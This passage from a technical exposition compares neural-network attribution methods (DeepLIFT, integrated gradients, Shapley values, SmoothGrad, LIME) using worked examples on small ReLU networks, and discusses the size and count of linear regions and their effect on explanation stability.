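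The biases receive no attribution because they are the same at the input and at the baseline. This removes a jump that gradient times input has at every threshold. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input is zero just below x = 10. At x = 10 + ε, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* points out, it assigns 10 + ε to x and −10 to the bias, although the output has risen only by ε. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline assigns ε to x.

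DeepLIFT also works better on logits than on probabilities, because a covariate's contribution to a probability can shrink when another covariate is redundant with it. Suppose p is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is x₁ = x₂ = 0, where p = 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, p rises to about 1 and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. If x₂ is also 100, p is still about 1, so each covariate gets 0.25. On the logit, x₁ gets 100 in both cases, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the logit for this reason.

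### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For a baseline x′ and an input x, averaging the gradient along the line between them gives the attribution

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In a piecewise-linear network, the line passes through a finite number of regions, and the gradient is constant in each. The integral is therefore a weighted average of local coefficients,

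IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Σᵣ ℓᵣ wᵢ⁽ʳ⁾,

where wᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the coefficient of covariate i in region r and ℓᵣ is the fraction of the line that lies in that region.

For the small network, the points between (0, 0) and (2, 1) have the form (2t, t). The sum inside h₂ is t, so h₂ is on from the start. The sum inside h₁ is 3t − 1, so h₁ switches on at t = 1/3. For the first third of the line the coefficients are (−1, 1), and for the rest they are (1, 3). The weighted averages are

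x₁: 1/3 · (−1) + 2/3 · 1 = 1/3

x₂: 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 3 = 7/3

which again gives attributions of 0.67 and 2.33. No region of the network has the coefficients 1/3 and 7/3. The average also conceals that x₁ lowers the output over the first third of the line and raises it afterwards.

The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), because adding up the slopes along the line gives the total change in output. If the baseline lies in the active region, the whole line does too, since the region is convex. Each integrated-gradients attribution is then the feature's local coefficient times its difference from its baseline value. With (1, 0.5) as the baseline, the attributions are 1 · 1 = 1 and 3 · 0.5 = 1.5.

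Shrikumar and colleagues had used the same kind of average in 2016, but only inside a single maxout unit. They split the change in the unit's inputs into segments, in each of which a different weighted sum is the largest, and averaged the sums' coefficients, weighted by segment length. Integrating along a straight line to divide up a total is an even older idea. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, integrated gradients apply the Aumann–Shapley method, a rule from economics for sharing a joint cost.

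The same paper warns that the integral is well defined when the gradient exists and is continuous, which need not be true of ReLU networks. This usually does no harm, because the line crosses each boundary at a single point, which adds nothing to the integral. It can matter when the line runs along a boundary. In the small network, the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the kink of h₂. The attributions are then 1 − s and 1 + s, where s is the value that the software uses for the slope of ReLU at zero. With the usual s = 0 they are 1 and 1, and with s = 1 they would be 0 and 2. Both pairs sum to the correct total of 2, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem.

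The original paper suggests a black image as the baseline for image models and all-zero word embeddings for text. It adds that if the output at the baseline is close to zero, one can ignore the baseline and treat the attributions as shares of the output itself. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth-system models, instead uses the long-term climatological mean of each input field, so an attribution shows how much a departure from normal conditions contributed to the forecast.

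### Where the two methods part

DeepLIFT matched integrated gradients exactly in the small network, as it would in any network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (leaving aside lines that run along a boundary). Each hidden unit's input, z, is a weighted sum of the covariates, so it changes at a constant rate along the line. The share of the change in z that occurs above zero therefore equals the share of the line on which the unit is on. The output adds up the hidden units, so averaging each unit's gradient separately gives the same result as averaging the whole gradient.

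In a deeper network, the sums of later units don't change at a constant rate. Consider

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

at (2, 1), with a zero baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1. The inner unit switches on halfway along the line, and the outer unit switches on at two thirds. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) for the first two thirds and (1, 1) for the last third, and integrated gradients assign 0.67 to x₁ and 0.33 to x₂. DeepLIFT sees the inner sum go from −1 to 1 and the outer sum go from −1 to 1, so both multipliers are 1/2. Its attributions are 2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.5 and 1 · 1/2 = 0.5. The outer unit is on for only a third of the line, but its sum rises three times as fast once the inner unit is on, so half of its change takes place above zero.

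DeepLIFT can also give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. Another way to write the function above is

f = u + ReLU(x₂ − 1 − u), with u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2).

Here the sum inside u goes from −2 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/3. The second unit's sum is −1 at both ends, so the unit is off at both and contributes nothing. DeepLIFT now assigns 0.67 and 0.33. Integrated gradients give these values for both versions, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

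Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's attributions correlated very highly with those of integrated gradients on most of the networks they tested, and they regard DeepLIFT as a good and faster approximation. The exception was a recurrent network for film reviews, whose gates multiply one unit's value by another's. Their version of DeepLIFT can violate completeness on such products. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (2, 1), its attributions sum to 2, while the output rises by only 1. The 2016 paper has a separate rule for products, which would assign 0.5 to each covariate and give the correct sum.

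In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well each method's attributions predicted the network's response to perturbed inputs. For ordinary networks on seven tabular datasets, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had almost identical errors. For example, both had an error of 13.81 on a home equity loan dataset with the smaller perturbations, compared with 14.52 for gradient times input. Gradient times input was never much worse on the other six datasets either, so using a baseline helped only modestly on tabular data.

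### Removing one covariate at a time

A more direct way to measure a contribution is to set one covariate to zero and see how much the output falls. Ancona and colleagues call this Occlusion-1. In the small network at (2, 1), this gives each covariate a contribution of 3, the fall in output calculated earlier.

This is also an average of coefficients, but along a different line. To remove x₁, we move from (2, 1) to (0, 1) with x₂ fixed. The coefficient of x₁ is 1 on the first half of that line and 2 on the second half, so its average is 1.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 3.

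The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a covariate's effect on the output over all the orders in which the covariates can be introduced. From (0, 0), setting only x₁ to 2 leaves the output at 0.5, as does setting only x₂ to 1. Whichever covariate comes second raises the output by 3, so each gets 3 in one order and 0 in the other, for an average of 1.5. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values, but the approximation is poor here.

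| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Occlusion-1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All five rows are correct calculations for the same network and input. Integrated gradients attribute more to x₂ because its coefficient is higher at every point on the line, where both covariates rise together. The Shapley value and Occlusion-1 use only the outputs with each covariate fully present or fully absent, and swapping the two covariates doesn't change those outputs.

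### ExactLine and the error of sampling

Software normally approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* how to compute the integral exactly for piecewise-linear networks. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where the line enters a new region.

For the first layer, finding where a unit's sum crosses zero takes one division. If the sum is q at the baseline and r at the input, it crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way. For h₁ in the small network, this is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. The crossings cut the line into pieces. Within each piece, the first layer's outputs change at a constant rate, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation there for the next layer. Summing the gradients at the midpoints of the final pieces, each weighted by its piece's length,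 then gives the exact integral. The output must be a logit, because a softmax would make the gradient vary within the pieces.

Sampling the gradient at only four evenly spaced points can make the attributions quite inaccurate. The usual method takes the gradient at the start of each quarter of the line, at t = 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. In the small network, these gradients are (0, 0), (−1, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 3). The first is zero because h₂ has a sum of exactly zero at the origin, and the libraries treat a unit with a zero sum as off. The resulting attributions are 0.5 and 1.75 instead of 0.67 and 2.33, and they sum to 2.25 instead of 3.

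Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the error on three classifiers of small colour photographs, with a black image as the baseline. They took enough samples for the attributions to sum to approximately the right total, as originally recommended, and compared the result with the exact values. They then counted the samples needed to bring the error reliably below 5%, both for the usual sum and for the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval. The counts are averages that exclude images needing more than 1,000 samples.

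| Network | Error at the recommended number of samples | Linear pieces on the line | Samples for 5% error, usual sum | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.0% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.1% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45.3% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The line crosses thousands of regions, but a few hundred samples are usually enough, which suggests that many neighbouring regions have similar coefficients or that their differences average out. The trapezoidal rule needs no more work per sample and was better on average, but worse for some images. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the exact calculation for small networks, where it took a few seconds at most. For larger networks, they suggest using the exact calculation on test images to decide how many samples to take.

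The errors of 24% to 45% are a reason for caution about the usual check, which compares the sum of the attributions with the true difference in output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two equals the numerical error of the path integral, and uses the gap as a proxy for that error. But the proof concerns the integral summed over all covariates, so if sampling overstates one covariate's attribution and understates another's by the same amount, the gap is zero even though both are wrong. A large gap therefore proves that there are too few samples, but there can be too few even when the gap is small. *GNN-VIEW* reports the gap for increasing numbers of steps and also tracks whether the attribution maps have stopped changing, which is a better test.

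### Sensitivity-n

In the small network, removing either covariate lowers the output by 3, and so does removing both. Two attributions can't match all three effects, because they would have to satisfy a₁ = 3, a₂ = 3 and a₁ + a₂ = 3.

Ancona and colleagues turn this observation into a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n covariates, their attributions sum to the change in output when those covariates are set to zero. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. When n is the total number of covariates, Sensitivity-n is completeness with a zero baseline, which integrated gradients satisfy. Ancona and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that gradient times input, LRP's epsilon rule, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that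 case, all five methods give the same attributions.

"Linearly" is slightly stronger than necessary. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is not linear, but all five methods pass every test on it with a zero baseline. The obstacle is interaction, where the effect of removing one covariate depends on whether another is present, and one number per covariate cannot record that dependence.

No method can pass for every n, so the random-group test described earlier measures how close each one comes. For each of 1,000 inputs per dataset, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 groups of each size, up to about 80% of the covariates. They scored each method by the average correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output.

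Occlusion-1 did best for very small groups, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. For larger groups, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP, at least on simpler models. For example, on one digit classifier, deleting pixels in the order given by Occlusion-1 changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by integrated gradients had the larger effect. When a stroke or a gap contains many similar pixels, deleting any one of them makes little difference, so Occlusion-1 gives them all low scores even if the network depends on them as a group.

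A high correlation shows that a method ranks groups of covariates well, but it is little evidence that the sums are correct, because doubling every attribution would leave the correlation unchanged.

### When the whole line is flat

Integrated gradients solve the zero-gradient problem only if the line from the baseline to the input crosses a region with nonzero coefficients. Pramanik and colleagues return to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), using the input (0, 0) and the baseline (−1, −1). The sum inside the unit goes from −4 to −2, so the unit stays off and both attributions are zero. They count this as a failure because large enough values of x₁ and x₂ would raise the output.

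But the output is zero at both ends of the line, so there is no difference to divide up. Pramanik and colleagues add that in networks with smooth units, such as softplus, the line can run through a nearly flat region and produce attributions close to zero. Completeness still holds, so the attributions can all be close to zero only if the outputs at the input and the baseline are close to each other. Pramanik and colleagues want to know whether some other change would affect the output, which cannot be determined from either the local coefficients or a comparison with this baseline.

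Their own method, HETA, scores each word in a text by combining three quantities: how strongly attention carries information from the word to the prediction, how curved the output is with respect to the word's embedding, and how much masking the word changes the predicted probabilities. The second quantity uses second derivatives, which are zero inside every region of a ReLU network, so it wouldn't help in their toy example, but it can add information in language models with smooth units.

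The evidence for HETA is hard to judge. One test used 2,000 texts, each combining a story excerpt with a science passage that answers a question. A method's score was its attribution on the relevant words in the science passage minus its attribution on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four language models, and integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28. But HETA's attributions are never negative and, according to the paper, sum to one after normalisation, so by that definition its score can't exceed 1.

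Dejl and colleagues give a more troubling example of a flat line, because both covariates are present and clearly matter. A unit in a heart-attack model computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ = 1 means the patient has chest pain and x₂ = 1 means the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both symptoms, the sum inside the unit falls from 0 at the zero baseline to −0.1, so the unit never switches on, and gradient times input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give (0, 0). Without the second symptom, the output would be 0.9.

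Attributions of 0.9 and −0.9 would also sum to zero, and the doctor would learn much more from them. Dejl and colleagues designed CAFE, a method that keeps separate positive and negative scores for each covariate so that such conflicts remain visible. With its conflict weighting at a medium setting, CAFE's error on the home equity data was 11.89, against 13.81 for integrated gradients. The improvement was small on most of the other datasets. Dejl and colleagues estimate that 49% of the units in their ordinary networks are in conflicts of this kind, based on the share of units that are off despite having nonzero inputs. This is probably too high, since a unit can also be off because all of its inputs push it down.

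A related problem arises when a prediction requires two patterns at once. Suppose a network computes min(a, b) as a − ReLU(a − b), where a and b measure how strongly each pattern is present. If a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 1, and removing either pattern would reduce it to 0. Yet the coefficient of b is zero along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so gradient times input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all assign 1 to a and 0 to b.

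The earlier DNA experiment, where DeepLIFT found both required patterns and gradient times input missed GATA, is a test of this kind. Sequences in the negative class contained only one of the two patterns, once or twice, so the network couldn't succeed by finding a single pattern. The network had one convolutional layer with 20 filters, followed by max-pooling and two layers of 200 units. It separated the classes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Shrikumar and colleagues used an input of all zeros as DeepLIFT's baseline. Once the mean weight at each position has been subtracted, this input produces the average response over the four bases.

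DeepLIFT's success shows that this network didn't combine the patterns the way min(a, b) does. The result also supports the zero-gradient objection less than it first appears to, because the hidden layers used PReLU, a version of leaky ReLU that learns its slope for negative sums. A unit with a negative sum therefore normally still has some gradient, and the coefficients for GATA were probably small rather than exactly zero. Slightly altering the pattern would then have changed the output very little, even though the sequence would not have belonged to the positive class without it.

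## How far from the data point do the coefficients hold?

At (2, 1) the small network has the coefficients (1, 3), which stay exact as long as both hidden units stay on. A doctor who wants to know what would happen if a patient were ten years older needs to know whether the coefficients still hold over a change that large. In a ReLU network, this can be calculated from the weights.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

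Inside the active region, each hidden unit's weighted sum zⱼ is a linear function of the covariates. A step of length r changes this sum by at most r‖∇zⱼ‖, and it does so when it runs along the gradient of zⱼ. The shortest step that brings the sum to zero, and so switches the unit, therefore has the length

dⱼ = |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that, for any number of layers, the smallest dⱼ over all hidden units is the distance from the input to the nearest boundary. At (2, 1), the sum inside h₁ is 2 and its gradient is (1, 1), so d₁ = 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. The sum inside h₂ is 1 and its gradient is (1, −1), so d₂ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The nearest boundary is therefore about 0.71 away, at (1.5, 1.5).

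For a unit in a deeper layer, the formula extends the sum's linear function beyond the active region, where it may no longer apply. An individual dⱼ can therefore be wrong, but the smallest dⱼ is still correct, because if a unit's computed switching point lies outside the region, the straight path to it must first cross the boundary of another unit, which has a smaller distance.

The calculation needs the gradient of every hidden unit, and one backward pass per unit would be slow. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the masks, which makes the network linear, and run it forward on a vector of zeros and on one vector per covariate, with a 1 for that covariate and 0 for the rest. In the small network, the zero vector gives the sums −1 and 0, and (1, 0) gives 0 and 1. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives the slopes of the two sums with respect to x₁, which are both 1. In training a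 digit classifier, this method was about twelve times faster than backpropagation. But it needs a vector for every covariate, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 covariates. Lee and colleagues did not compute exact distances for images of that size.

On the four-layer digit classifier, half of the 10,000 test images were within 0.0006 of the nearest boundary. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on the standard scale of 256 grey levels is 0.0039, more than six times that distance. The test image farthest from a boundary was 0.0091 away.

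These distances are cautious in one respect, since crossing a boundary needn't change the coefficients much. When a single unit switches off, the coefficients lose the amount that it contributed,

(∂f/∂hⱼ) · ∇zⱼ,

where ∂f/∂hⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's value. For h₂ this is −1 · (1, −1) = (−1, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 3) gives the coefficients on the other side, (2, 2). A very near boundary with a tiny jump does less harm to an explanation than a more distant one with a large jump, so it is worth computing both.

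### How far one covariate can move alone

The distance of 0.71 belongs to a step that lowers x₁ and raises x₂ at the same time. People usually ask about one covariate. If only xᵢ changes, unit j switches when xᵢ has changed by

−zⱼ / (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ).

For x₁ this gives −2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, so x₁ can fall by 1 before the coefficients change to (2, 2), and it can rise without limit. For x₂ the two values are −2 and +1, so x₂ can fall by 2 or rise by 1.

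Lee and colleagues find the same limits without gradients. They increase the step until the activation pattern changes, then use binary search to find where the change first occurs. This is reliable because the regions are convex.

In the original units, the input (2, 1) is a 63-year-old with a blood value of 2. The coefficients hold for ages from 45 to 72 if the blood value stays at 2, and for blood values above 1.5 if the age stays at 63. For the same patient at 83, the age coefficient of ⅓ per year predicts a rise of 6.67 in the output. The output actually rises by 5.44, because the coefficient drops to 2/9 per year at age 72.

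Changing two covariates at once can alter the activation pattern even if neither change would do so alone. At (1.2, 1.8), both covariates are within their own ranges, but x₁ is smaller than x₂, so h₂ is off. Because the region is convex, the pattern stays the same if the absolute changes add up to no more than the smallest single allowance, here 1. If every covariate can change by up to r at the same time, r is safe up to the smallest ratio of |zⱼ| to the sum of the absolute slopes in ∇zⱼ, which is 0.5 at (2, 1). These distances depend on how the covariates are scaled, so they need units, as the coefficients do.

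### How many regions are there?

A network with N hidden units has 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns, but most of them never occur. With one hidden layer of m units and n covariates, the boundaries are m hyperplanes, and in general position these cut the space into

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m units. The small network has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!.

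Deep networks can have many more regions than this because their boundaries bend. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) lists an upper bound that raises the count for one layer to the power of the number of layers. For three hidden layers of 32 units and two covariates, this gives 529³, or about 148 million regions. Hanin and Rolnick show that typical networks have far fewer. They prove that, for random weights and biases under fairly mild conditions, the number of regions per unit of volume is on average at most (TN)ⁿ/n!, where T is a constant that does not depend directly on depth. Their experiments suggest a total of about Nⁿ/n! over the whole input space. For N = 96 units and n = 2 covariates, this is 96²/2 = 4,608, about as many as if all the units were in one layer.

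Training could in principle undo this, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on tasks that should reward extra regions, such as memorising random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions started near 4,608 and grew by no more than a small factor. A straight line through the origin and an image of a handwritten digit crossed roughly 96 regions in a network with 96 units, even after the network had memorised wrong labels. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, where many units share weights, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result.

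"Few" regions can still be a very large number. The heart-disease network described earlier also has 96 hidden units but has 22 covariates, and 96²²/22! is about 3.6 × 10²². When a network has more covariates than hidden units, the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ, which rules out nothing. The low counts therefore don't imply that a given patient's region contains any other patient.

The density of boundaries near real data matters more for explanations than the total. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure it by adding a little random noise to the biases and calculating how much boundary to expect per unit of volume around an input. For one hidden layer, this is

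Σⱼ ‖∇zⱼ‖ · ρ(zⱼ),

where ρ is the normal density of the noise. The formula uses the same two quantities as the distance, so a unit adds most when its sum is near zero and its gradient is long. With a noise level of 1, the small network has a density of 0.42 at (2, 1) and 0.87 at (1.1, 1), which is closer to both boundaries. In deeper networks, Patel and Montúfar count only the units that can still affect the output.

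They also describe experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the data drops sharply late in training. With fewer regions, the coefficients should hold over a wider area. However, such networks tend to be nearly constant within large areas, and a coefficient near zero does little to explain why the prediction is high or low.

### A credit model with almost one linear model per record

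Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on one of their real datasets, published by the credit-scoring company FICO, which has 9,871 records with 35 covariates. The training set was 80% of the records, about 7,900, and these fell into 7,423 regions, each with its own linear model. Since each of these regions contains at least one training record, at least 93% of them contain exactly one.

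Sudjianto and colleagues report that 98.2% of the regions contain either a single record or only records with the same outcome. They see this as a sign of overfitting, call the local models in such regions unreliable, and would interpret only the larger regions.

This is too strict if the aim is to explain the network. The coefficients for a region with one record are as exact as any others, and training did not fit them to that record alone, because all the regions share the same weights. But the single record limits what we can learn about borrowers from the coefficients, because a statistician can't check a slope against the data in its own region with only one data point.

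The 7,423 models were also much less varied than one would expect from their number. Sudjianto and colleagues applied the ten models with the most records to the entire training set, far outside the models' own regions. Nine of them predicted defaults well, and many had similar coefficients. This agrees with work by Gamba and colleagues. As Plate and colleagues summarise it, trained networks have many neighbouring regions with similar linear functions, so a count of regions overstates how nonlinear the network is.

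Sudjianto and colleagues address this problem by merging regions. Their algorithm represents each region by the average of its training records and joins neighbouring regions whose coefficients and intercepts are similar. It adds any group with too few records, for instance fewer than 30, to a larger group nearby, and then fits a new linear or logistic regression to each group's records. The table shows the effect on four datasets. Each test result is an average over 100 repetitions, given as the area under the ROC curve (AUC, higher is better) or the mean squared error (MSE, lower is better).

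| Dataset | Local models in one trained network | Regions with one record or one outcome | Test result of the network | Test result after merging | Average number of merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit records | 7,423 | 98.2% | AUC 0.800 | AUC 0.805 | 1.55 |
| Two concentric circles | 530 | 84.9% | AUC 0.917 | AUC 0.872 | 9.38 |
| Boston house prices | 155 | 52.9% | MSE 0.0074 | MSE 0.0079 | 3.95 |
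| An oscillating curve | 64 | not reported | MSE 0.0486 | MSE 0.0721 | 10.28 |

For the credit records, merging often left a single group, which means an ordinary logistic regression did as well as the network. On the circles and the curve, where the true relationship bends sharply, merging reduced accuracy considerably.

A second credit example used home loans and a much smaller network, with two layers of five units. Merging reduced its 62 regions to three, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The three groups correspond to borrowers with low, middling and high credit quality, and their coefficients differ in ways that make sense to a lender. For example, a longer time horizon lowers the predicted risk of default for the weakest borrowers and raises it for the strongest.

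The merged models are useful, but they no longer explain the original network, because their coefficients come from new regressions and the network only sorts the borrowers into groups. Sudjianto and colleagues also compute p-values and confidence intervals for the merged coefficients, but these are probably too optimistic, because they used the same data to form the groups and to test the coefficients.

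### Why do saliency maps look noisy?

Saliency maps of photographs, which plot the gradient of an image classifier, usually show scattered bright pixels, many of them in the background. One might expect a cleaner picture if neighbouring regions have similar coefficients. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) reviews three explanations for the scattered pixels and adds a fourth.

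One explanation for the noise is that the network really does depend on scattered pixels, which would make the noise accurate information about the network. Another is that the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU or max-pooling unit switches, which would make the noise meaningless local variation. Saturation, the problem of zero gradients from the previous section, can explain why important pixels look dark but not why unimportant ones look bright. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the noise to irrelevant parts of the image that pass through the ReLU units because the network never learned to filter them out.

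To test whether the noise in saliency maps is accurate, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training image in a set of small colour photographs with a patch of 10 by 10 random pixels. The patch contains no information about the label, and the trained network was about as accurate as before. Its saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch, and Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be inaccurate.

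I think this conclusion confuses the network with the task. A nonzero coefficient for a random pixel means that changing the pixel changes the class score, and the algebra of local coefficients guarantees that this is exactly true of the network. The experiment shows that the network responds to pixels that are useless for the task, which supports Kim and colleagues' explanation but doesn't make the gradient inaccurate. A second experiment also fits this reading. On 100 images, blanking out the network's intermediate responses to the object reduced its preference for the correct class more than blanking out its responses to the background. Yet maps of those responses showed that the network passed on object and background information to a similar degree.

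Kim and colleagues also traced the gradient backwards through a large image classifier. Gradient values in the background were fairly small in the later layers, but grew towards the input as the backward pass multiplied them by each layer's weights. Other researchers they cite found much cleaner saliency maps in networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to alter the prediction. Since the gradients were computed the same way, much of the noise must come from the network.

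Their remedy, RectGrad, stops the backward signal at every unit whose value times its gradient falls below a threshold. The resulting maps show little besides the object. With the threshold at zero, RectGrad amounts to guided backpropagation times the input. In the small network at (2, 1), it then blocks h₂ and assigns 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The correct products of coefficient and value are 2 and 3, so RectGrad ranks the two inputs in the wrong order despite its cleaner maps.

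### Averaging gradients and fitting lines

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with jumps in the gradient by averaging them out. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and takes the mean. For a network with one hidden layer, we can work out the mean exactly. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s in every covariate, a unit that is on at the input stays on in a fraction

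Φ(dⱼ/s)

of the copies, where dⱼ is the distance to its boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.2 at (2, 1), the nearer unit stays on in 99.98% of the copies, and the average gradient is practically (1, 3). With s = 1, h₁ stays on in 92% of the copies and h₂ in 76%, and the average gradient is (1.08, 2.60).

SmoothGrad thus reproduces the local coefficients only if the noise is small compared with the distance to the boundary. For the median image in the digit classifier of Lee and colleagues, noise of a single grey level would switch the nearest unit in about 44% of the noisy copies. With any noise large enough to see, SmoothGrad would average gradients over many regions. This average is the gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the same noise. It may well be more useful to someone who considers tiny changes in brightness irrelevant,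 but it doesn't describe the linear model that produced the prediction.

LIME, the sampling method from earlier sections, fits a line to the network's outputs instead of averaging its gradients. Under simple conditions the two methods give the same answer. Suppose that the perturbations ε are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and that we fit an ordinary least-squares regression to very many samples. The slope for covariate i is then the covariance between εᵢ and the output divided by the variance of εᵢ. Integration by parts turns this into an average derivative:

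E[εᵢ f(x + ε)] / s² = E[∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε)].

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad, so the regression slopes at (2, 1) with s = 1 are also 1.08 and 2.60. Weighting nearby samples more heavily has the same effect as using less noise, provided the weights follow a normal curve. The equality fails if LIME penalises large coefficients or perturbs an image by switching whole patches on and off.

LIME's fitted line also may not match the network's output at the data point, because it passes through the average output of the samples. In this example, that average is 3.40, while the network's output at (2, 1) is 3.5. However, LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on systems whose weights are secret.

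If every sample stays inside the active region, one linear function fits them all, and three evaluations, at (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1), give its two slopes and intercept exactly. The large differences reported earlier between LIME runs with different random seeds can arise only when samples reach beyond the region or when LIME perturbs something other than the covariates.

### Training for larger regions

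Instead of averaging over small regions, one can train a network to have larger ones. Lee and colleagues first considered adding the distance to the nearest boundary to the training objective. This proved awkward to optimise, partly because only one unit at a time determines the distance. They replaced it with a penalty on every hidden unit,

‖∇zⱼ‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |zⱼ|),

averaged over the units and added to the usual loss. The first term keeps the unit's gradient short, and the second pushes its sum at least 1 away from zero. Both are necessary. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by 0.1 would shorten its gradient, but it would shrink its sum by the same factor and leave the distance unchanged. Once |zⱼ| is at least 1, the distance is at least 1/‖∇zⱼ‖, so a shorter gradient does guarantee a larger region.

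The table compares an ordinary digit classifier with two that Lee and colleagues trained in this way. The fourth column shows how much any one pixel can change, while the others stay fixed, without switching a unit.

| Training | Test accuracy | Median distance to a boundary | Median safe change of any one pixel | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
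| With penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.0530 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.1593 | 8,523 |

In the ordinary network, no two test images share a region, so each has its own set of coefficients. The milder penalty makes the median distance about 15 times larger with no visible loss of accuracy. The stronger one makes it about 50 times larger, but the error rate rises from about 2% to about 3%. The amount a single pixel can change while the coefficients still hold grows from about one grey level to about 40 on the usual pixel scale. Some regions of the network trained with the stronger penalty contain both 1s and 7s that look alike, so the same coefficients explain its predictions for both digits.

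A recurrent network that identifies speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels gave a similar result. The median distance grew from 0.000061 to 0.000207 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.00125 with accuracy at 97%. Lee and colleagues used the test data to choose the settings, so these accuracies are somewhat inflated.

The method did much less for a large image classifier. Computing exact distances took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed when every pixel value could move by up to 8/256. The median change over random perturbations fell from 777 to 732, about 6%, and accuracy stayed at about 81%. Even this may overstate the gain, because they measured the absolute change in the gradient, which a penalty that shortens gradients throughout the network could reduce without making the pattern of coefficients any more stable.

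A network trained in this way still has exact local coefficients, an advantage over SmoothGrad and LIME. But it is a different network, so this can't help with a model already in use. Plate and colleagues propose a method that reduces the number of regions after training. It shifts the biases of units that are almost always off or almost always on, so that they stop switching, and merges units that switch together. This cut the time to optimise a chemical process by 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference. They did not test the method on explanations, and it also alters the model slightly.

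### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

When regions are small, someone can change an explanation by altering the input too slightly for anyone to notice. In the small network, the input (1.1, 1) gives an output of 2.6 and coefficients of (1, 3). At (1.02, 1.03), less than 0.09 away, the output is still 2.6, but h₂ is off and the coefficients are (2, 2), so x₂ no longer has three times the coefficient of x₁.

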